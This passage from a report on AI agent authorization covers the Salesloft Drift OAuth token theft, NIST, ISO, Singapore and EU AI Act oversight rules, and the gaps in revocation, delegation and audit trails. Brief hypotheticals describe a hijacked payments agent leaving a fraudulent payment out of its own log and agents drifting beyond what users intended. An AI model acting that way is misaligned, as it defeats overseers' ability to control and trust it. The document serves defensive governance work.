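All of this shows what companies can buy or install, but not how many use it. The MCP extension is off by default, and its announcement doesn't say how many organizations have turned it on. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP development kits, but a developer who downloads a kit may not use any authorization. The evidence for AAuth's use is weaker. In June, Hardt claimed three deployments and four in preparation, but the count is his own, and the IETF minutes don't name any of them.

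### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is Salesloft's AI chat agent for company websites. Many Salesloft customers had used OAuth tokens to connect Drift to their customer records in Salesforce. In August 2025, attackers downloaded data using stolen copies of those tokens, which Salesforce accepted as valid credentials. Google found that the attackers didn't exploit any vulnerability in Salesforce itself (Krebs on Security, 2025).

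| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 August | First known use of the tokens to take Salesforce data |
| 9 August | Attackers use other Drift tokens to open a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes |
| 18 August | Last day of the theft that Google identified, though it may have continued |
| 19 August | Salesloft confirms the breach |
| 20 August | Salesloft asks customers to reconnect Drift, which invalidates the old tokens |
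| 26 August | Google warns publicly that attackers used stolen tokens |

Wiz, a cloud security company, reported the mailbox theft. Field Effect's *Threat actors target Salesforce instances via Salesloft Drift integration* (2025) reports that Salesloft revoked all connections between Drift and Salesforce, apparently the day after it confirmed the breach. That would be about 12 days after the first known misuse. A Google analyst quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* said more than 700 organizations were "potentially impacted", which is not a count of confirmed thefts.

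Nearly all of the 12 days passed before anyone decided to revoke, so very little of that time was an exposure window in the strict sense. Faster delivery of revocations would have shortened the 12 days by at most one, and Google has confirmed theft only up to two days before the mass revocation.

Earlier detection would have done the most to shorten the exposure. The attackers automated the theft with a Python program, and Field Effect describes systematic queries of customers' support cases, accounts and users. If Drift normally looked up one website visitor at a time, an alert on bulk queries could have revealed the theft on the first day. An hourly cap on the records Drift could read would have limited the loss even if nobody had seen the alert.

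*UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the attackers had refresh tokens as well as access tokens, so short-lived access tokens might not have helped much. Binding the tokens to a private key could have prevented the theft, provided that the attackers couldn't reach the key.

Revoking the tokens also didn't end the customers' exposure. Daily Security Review's *Salesloft Breach Exposes OAuth Tokens Used in Salesforce Data-Theft Campaign* quotes Salesloft's conclusion that the attackers were mainly looking for credentials, such as passwords and access keys for Amazon's cloud. Any credentials they found in the Salesforce data kept working until the customer replaced them. Salesloft didn't mention the stolen tokens in its 20 August notice, so customers who relied on it had no reason to look for exposed credentials until Google's warning six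 days later.

The first round of revocation was also too narrow. It covered Drift's connections to Salesforce but not its email tokens, which attackers had already used on 9 August. Google later revoked the affected email tokens and advised customers to treat any token for Drift's integrations as compromised, according to Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025). Customers could follow that advice quickly only if they had a list of everything they had connected to Drift.

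## What governance frameworks ask for, and why practice falls short

Each Drift customer could have decided to keep a list of everything connected to it, without any new protocol. Governance frameworks are meant to prompt such decisions. A framework may be a law, a management standard or an official guideline, and it sets out what an organization must achieve, usually without specifying the protocol. The frameworks most closely related to agents' permissions come from NIST, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), Singapore and the European Union. Of these, only the EU's is a law that binds companies, and its rules on human oversight don't apply yet.

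### NIST's work in progress

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. ANSI, which coordinates US standards, lists three aims in its notice *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026): industry-led standards, community-led open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST's role includes hosting technical meetings and analyzing gaps, according to its *AI Agent Standards Initiative*.

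NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative is voluntary. Mondaq's legal commentary, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, predicts that NIST will coordinate rather than mandate, and says its guidelines could become de facto standards. It also says agent risk has become a "regulatory compliance obligation", which goes too far, because the initiative doesn't oblige any company to do anything. A customer could still bind a supplier to the guidelines by writing them into a contract.

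NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, published a concept paper 12 days before the launch. In it, Booth and colleagues ask how to give an unpredictable agent least privilege. They propose five areas of work: identifying agents, authorizing them, linking them to the users who delegate to them, logging their actions, and tracking the data that influences them. Tracking data is the most relevant to Alice's forged invoice. If the gateway had a record that a new account number came from an emailed document, a policy could require a person to confirm it.

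The paper covers stopping agents in less detail. Its only direct question about revocation concerns cryptographic keys, and it doesn't cover cancelling a task or what information an agent should get when it is refused. Booth and colleagues suggest withdrawing an agent's identity across several systems with SCIM, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, which companies use to create and remove accounts automatically. A company could use SCIM to delete the payments agent's accounts at the bank and the procurement service together, but deleting an account doesn't necessarily invalidate the tokens already issued to it. The first phase also excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so it won't help a supplier that gets an order from a stranger's agent.

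*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. Galluzzo's talk on 10 November still described the demonstration project as planned. A week later, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* listed the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". The center had published a summary of the responses and was taking further comments on a rolling basis, but it had not yet published a draft project description.

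*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the clearest statement of what NIST wants. The blog post, published on 27 October, sets out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarizes in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved as the stakes rise. The agent's permissions should be kept separate from its decisions about what to try, so that a persuasive prompt can't expand those permissions. The principles also call for an audit trail that the agent can't alter. This is stronger than the concept paper's question about how agents could log their own actions reliably, because a hijacked payments agent could leave the fraudulent payment out of its own log.

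NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. The project is supposed to close that gap and produce a practice guide with working examples. In September, NIST (2026) finalized related guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

NIST is also planning guidance that could carry more weight in government. Its Special Publication 800-53 is a catalog of security controls that US federal agencies must use and companies may adopt. An overlay adapts the catalog to one kind of system. In *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS), NIST proposes one overlay for single agents and another for systems of several agents, like Alice's two. So far the project has issued a concept paper, in August 2025, and an annotated outline for predictive AI, in January 2026. The project was called COSAiS until October, when NIST renamed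 it to comply with an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage.

### What ISO and Singapore ask for

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers the policies, roles and procedures by which an organization manages its AI systems. It is voluntary, but an independent auditor can certify that an organization meets it, and customers can demand the certificate. The organization assesses its risks, compares its measures with a list of controls in an annex, and justifies any control it leaves out. The controls include assigning responsibility for AI systems, dividing responsibilities with suppliers and customers, monitoring systems in operation and keeping event logs.

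None of these controls specifies how an agent should authenticate or how soon a service must reject a revoked token. Alice's company could therefore show an auditor that someone is responsible for the payments agent and that the company keeps logs, even if the agent shares a key with the reporting job. The auditor would have a stronger case against the shared key if the company's own policy prohibited it.

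The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, addresses agents directly. It is also voluntary, though organizations remain legally responsible for what their agents do. It recommends giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires, and an identity of its own, tied to a person, department or supervising agent. A user shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than the user has, which is the attenuation rule applied to the step from Alice to the payments agent. The organization should also record what the user delegated.

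The framework also recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline. It acknowledges that identity systems for agents are still developing. Alice's company could follow all of this advice and still have to choose its own protocol for each part.

### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, guard against relying on it too much, and override or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Other articles require automatic event logs and oblige organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,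 training and authority.

Article 14 probably doesn't cover Alice's payment run. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, but not paying supplier invoices. If the company used a similar agent to filter job applications, Article 14 would normally apply.

Article 14 doesn't mention credentials, so it is unclear whether a stop button would comply if it shut down the agent's program but left its tokens valid. The phrase "in a safe state" supports a stricter reading, since stopping Alice's agent after it paid invoice 36 but before it marked the invoice as paid would probably not leave the accounts in a safe state. On that reading, a provider would have to arrange both to revoke the tokens and to clean up unfinished work, but the text doesn't explain how.

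Technical standards were supposed to supply such details, but they weren't ready in time. That was one of the European Commission's main reasons for proposing a delay in November 2025. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. The law moved the duties for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028.

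| Framework | Binding or voluntary | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding for high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | In use since December 2023 |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary | Published January 2026 |
| NIST's concept paper and design principles | Voluntary | Practice guide still to come |
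| NIST's SP 800-53 overlays for agents | Catalog mandatory for US federal agencies, voluntary for companies | No agent overlay issued |

These frameworks depend heavily on human oversight, and NIST is the most cautious about it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, compares frequent approval requests to an attack in which someone sends login prompts to a victim's phone until the victim accepts one. Fisher and Galluzzo also warn about elicitation, an MCP feature for requesting more information from the user during a job. A request for Alice's password could arrive the same way, and if she answered it, the agent could impersonate her. One remedy they mention is a "flight plan", a set of actions that a person approves before the agent starts. For Alice, that could be the list of 200 payments.

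### Three gaps between the frameworks and practice

A company can fall short of these frameworks for three reasons, each with a different remedy. First, there may be no finished specification for what a framework calls for, so standards bodies have to write one. Second, the specification may be finished but not implemented in products, so vendors have to add support. Third, the company's product may already have the feature, but the company has to turn it on.

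| Control | What the frameworks ask for | Finished specification? | Evidence of adoption | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own identity | NIST and Singapore: a separate, traceable identity for each agent | Yes, though labels that mark a client as an AI agent are still in draft | Estimates run from 21% to 36% of organizations | Unused feature |
| Attenuated delegation | NIST: minimal access. Singapore: no more authority than the user has | Partly. A server can narrow a token, but a service can't verify the whole chain | No survey measures it. In Kiteworks' survey, 26% restrict agents to an authorized task and set of data | Missing protocol |
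| Revocation mid-task | NIST: revocable access. Singapore: a way to take agents offline. EU: a stop procedure | Yes for tokens and sessions, no for tasks | In Okta's survey, 26% can revoke within minutes. Eight organizations joined the first test of the final event specifications | Missing support |
| Meaningful refusal | Nothing specific, only human approval of important actions | Only for a missing scope or a fresh login. Requestable denials are in draft | None for requestable denials | Missing protocol |
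| Audit trail | NIST: a trail the agent can't alter. EU and ISO: event logs. Singapore: a record of delegations | Not needed inside one company, and not available between companies | In Strata's survey, 28% can reliably trace agents' actions to a human sponsor | Unused feature |

Identity is arguably an unused feature, because companies can already register an agent as a separate OAuth client, either by hand or with a service like AGNTCY's. The evidence for this is indirect, since no survey asked companies that share credentials whether their products offered an alternative. Some may be using services that accept only a single key, in which case the problem is missing support.

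The same uncertainty affects the audit trail, because programs that share a key look the same in a log. A company that gives each agent its own identity therefore also gets much of its internal audit trail. But the bank, the accounting firm and Alice's company have no agreed way to join their records.

The standards for revoking an OAuth token and for reporting that a session has ended are finished. Vendors still have to implement them, but MCP doesn't require products to support revocation. There is no finished protocol for cancelling Alice's run as a task, since missions exist only in drafts.

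Inside one organization, the authorization server can attenuate the checking agent's permissions by issuing it a narrower token, so a company that doesn't request one isn't using a feature it already has. But no protocol yet lets an outside procurement service check every delegation in the chain for itself.

The frameworks barely mention refusals. A regulator can require a person to approve large payments without considering how the agent finds out that approval is possible. SpruceID, an identity software vendor, has proposed that an agent lacking a permission should send a human approver or another authorized agent a request that the recipient can understand without further context. McGuinness's profile could carry such a request. Vendors have less reason to implement these requests until a framework calls for them.

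### Testing the explanations

Unfinished standards are one reason practice falls short, but not the main one, because companies don't do best where the standards are oldest. OAuth has given each client its own identifier since 2012, yet agents still commonly share service accounts, so two agents in the same finance department may have the same key. Missing standards do explain why no product can cancel a task at several unrelated services or prove a long delegation chain to a party with no prior connection to it.

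A second explanation is that nobody is in charge of agents' access. The Zenity survey suggests that many agents have no owner. This would account for forgotten agents and slow shutdowns, because an employee who finds a suspicious agent first has to find someone with the authority to stop it. But the surveys don't compare companies whose agents have clear owners with those whose agents don't. A larger company could have both vaguer ownership and more shared keys because it runs more agents. The explanation is plausible, and ISO/IEC 42001 directly addresses unclear ownership, but nobody has shown that certification reduces credential sharing.

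Older systems are a real obstacle at the services agents connect to. Static keys were common even on the MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues scanned. A company can work around this with a gateway:

1. The payments agent authenticates to the gateway with its own short-lived credential.
2. The gateway checks the company's policy and records which agent made the request and for whom.
3. The gateway adds the old service's static key, which the agent never receives, and forwards the request.
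4. To stop the agent, the manager blocks it at the gateway. The reporting job, which uses the same key through the same gateway, keeps running.

The old service's log still can't distinguish the two programs, and anyone who steals the key can bypass the gateway. But the gateway gives the company separate identities, a policy check and fast revocation on its own side. The old service's reliance on static keys is therefore a weaker excuse for lacking these controls than it seems, though running a gateway costs money and creates a single point of failure.

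Fisher and Galluzzo mostly blame haste. Companies want a return on their AI spending, and a long-lived API key is often the fastest way to get an agent working. They base this on public comments and conversations with the industry, not on measurements. But they also describe the same failings as decades old, so rapid deployment probably multiplied bad habits that companies already had.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* warns that governance will struggle to keep pace with agents and calls for early standards that NIST revises often. For example, NIST's project took from February to October to move from a concept paper to a set of principles, and MCP's authorization rules went through a full revision in that time.

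A reader from the software company Atsign told NIST that guidance won't change habits that people formed because they were quickest, and that the safe method has to become the easiest one. Atsign sells such a method, but Sohail's results for Smithery, which requires a login for the servers it hosts, also suggest that a vendor's defaults could do more to change practice than another guideline.

The last explanation, weak enforcement, is the hardest to test because there has been so little enforcement. NIST can't penalize a company for ignoring its principles, and a company that doesn't follow an ISO standard can at worst lose its certificate. The EU can fine companies under the AI Act, but not yet for breaches of Article 14. After December 2027, researchers could compare agents that screen job applicants with agents that pay invoices in the same companies. If only the hiring agents had tested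 stop procedures, the law would be the likely reason. But enforcement only helps where someone has specified what companies must do. A bank and a procurement service can't cancel a task together, even under threat of a fine, if they have no common way to identify it.

### Would existing standards be enough?

Fisher and Galluzzo make the best case that companies already have most of what they need. They argue that companies can already use OAuth, SPIFFE and key-bound tokens to issue narrow credentials, each restricted to one service. Falling back on shared and static credentials, they say, revives problems the industry has spent decades trying to eliminate. They expect the standards to evolve and don't claim that they are complete.

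They also point to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension finished in 2023 that addresses the weakness of scopes. Instead of asking only for `payments:create`, the payments agent could send a structured request:

```json
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "supplier_payment",
    "locations": ["https://payments.bank.example"],
    "actions": ["create"],
    "max_amount": {"currency": "USD", "value": "10000"},
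    "batch": "batch-11"
  }
]
```

The bank can show these details to Alice when she approves the request and include them in the token. The payment service then checks each payment against them. The standard defines the general structure, but each service defines its own types and their specific fields, such as `max_amount` and `batch` here. That is enough between Alice's company and its bank, as long as the bank supports the extension.

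The identity row of the table supports this view most strongly. The audit row supports it for records inside one company, and the revocation row supports it for tokens and sessions. For attenuated delegation, existing standards are enough when a single authorization server handles every hop. Surveys also find the most basic failures in these areas, so a company that still shares keys among agents has little reason to wait for a new specification.

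Using only finished standards, a company could give Alice's agent its own client, limit it to $10,000 per payment in this batch, and issue five-minute tokens bound to a key. If a manager then revoked the agent's access at the bank, the agent could make at most 15 more payments, and fewer if the bank received session events. The log would identify both Alice and the agent.

The refusal row doesn't support the view, nor do the parts of the table on whole tasks and dealings between companies. One reader told NIST that an agent gets its authorization at one moment and then switches tools, delegates or finds another route to its goal, so every permission can be valid while the work drifts from what the person intended. A policy check at each payment partly answers this objection, because the bank can refuse a payment outside the batch, but it doesn't help when the finance director has postponed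 the batch and the bank hasn't been told.

Even finished standards may not yet be dependable in practice. In March, a community group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) responded to NIST's separate request for information on securing agents. The group described identity and access infrastructure as "still maturing in its use and deployment" and saw a mismatch between what people expect of it and what organizations have implemented.

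The existing standards are weakest for consumers. If Alice used a personal agent to pay her household bills, no employer would register it, run a gateway or watch its sessions, and her bank might be unable to tell the agent from her. Fisher and Galluzzo report that the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at agent credentials bound to a user's identity, but that the work is at an early stage. They expect people to keep sharing their passwords with agents until it produces something as easy as typing a password.
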